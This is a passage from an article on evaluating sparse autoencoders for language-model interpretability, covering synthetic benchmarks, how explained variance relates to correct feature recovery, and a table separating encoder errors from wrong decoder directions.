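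In the results of Korznikov and colleagues, explained variance also ranked the designs correctly. At k = 20, TopK had the highest explained variance (0.897) and average cosine similarity (0.644), followed on both measures by JumpReLU and then BatchTopK, with Matryoshka lowest (0.773 and 0.309). A higher score can therefore go with better recovery, but the Matching Pursuit results show that this does not always hold when designs choose their latents in different ways.

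### Whether synthetic data assumes the answer

All these experiments build activations from sparse features with fixed directions. SAE research is still trying to find out whether real activations have this form, and good results on synthetic data cannot settle that question. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that some features may not be linear and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model. They argue that the benchmark is still useful as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model, where they may not hold.

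This argument works only if the synthetic data is no harder than real data in other ways, but it may well be harder. Two random directions in the 100-dimensional space of Korznikov and colleagues typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, five times as much as in Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the overlap in SynthSAEBench to what a billion features would cause in a model of Gemma's size, but nobody knows how many features Gemma has.

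Whether SAEs recover the right features can depend on the synthetic data used to test them. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) tested SAEs on 16 synthetic datasets with 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions. Most SAE designs recovered the features well when there were few of them and their frequencies were even, but recovery fell sharply as the number of features grew and the frequencies became more uneven. Choi and colleagues suggest that this is why some earlier studies reported success and others failure. They also say it is unclear which setting is most like a real model.

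They also show that the failures were avoidable. Their method replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation, then adjusts the dictionary to fit the resulting values. It recovered the features almost perfectly on all 16 datasets, so the activations contained enough information to identify the features that the ordinary SAEs missed. Across the datasets, methods that recovered more of the features also agreed more closely between training runs. Researchers can measure this agreement on real models too.

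Evidence from real models also gives the synthetic results some support. The advantage that Karvonen and colleagues found for the latents of Matryoshka SAEs grows with the size of the SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* avoids the need for a list of features by testing whether SAEs improve on existing methods in practical classification tasks. This test shows whether the latents are useful, but useful latents could still be mixtures of features.

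The synthetic experiments prove that an SAE can have high explained variance and still learn the wrong features, even at the right L0 and even when correct features exist to be found. They don't establish that SAEs for language models have done this. How often it happens in practice depends on properties of real activations that nobody has measured.

### What a low score rules out

A low score shows that the SAE's reconstructions miss much of the variation in the activations. Its latents, with the values the encoder gives them, cannot then be a complete account of what the layer represents. It is tempting to conclude that the directions are wrong as well, but Choi and colleagues found a clear exception. They kept the trained decoders fixed and replaced the encoder's values with values optimised for each activation:

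| SAE | True features | Matched cosine similarity | Explained variance with encoder | Explained variance with optimised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.659 | 0.885 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.812 | 0.920 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.268 | 0.249 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.400 | 0.423 |

The first SAE found nearly all the right directions, yet it explained less variance than the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues that found fewer than a tenth of them. The problem was its encoder, because better values for the same latents removed two thirds of the unexplained variance, with slightly fewer latents active. In the last two rows the directions were poor, and optimising the values made little difference.

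The same check is possible on a real model, since it needs only the activations and the trained decoder. If optimising the latent values at a similar L0 raises the score substantially, the encoder causes much of the error. Otherwise, the directions may be wrong, or the SAE may have too few active latents, like the correct SAE in the toy model that had to represent 11 features with five latents.
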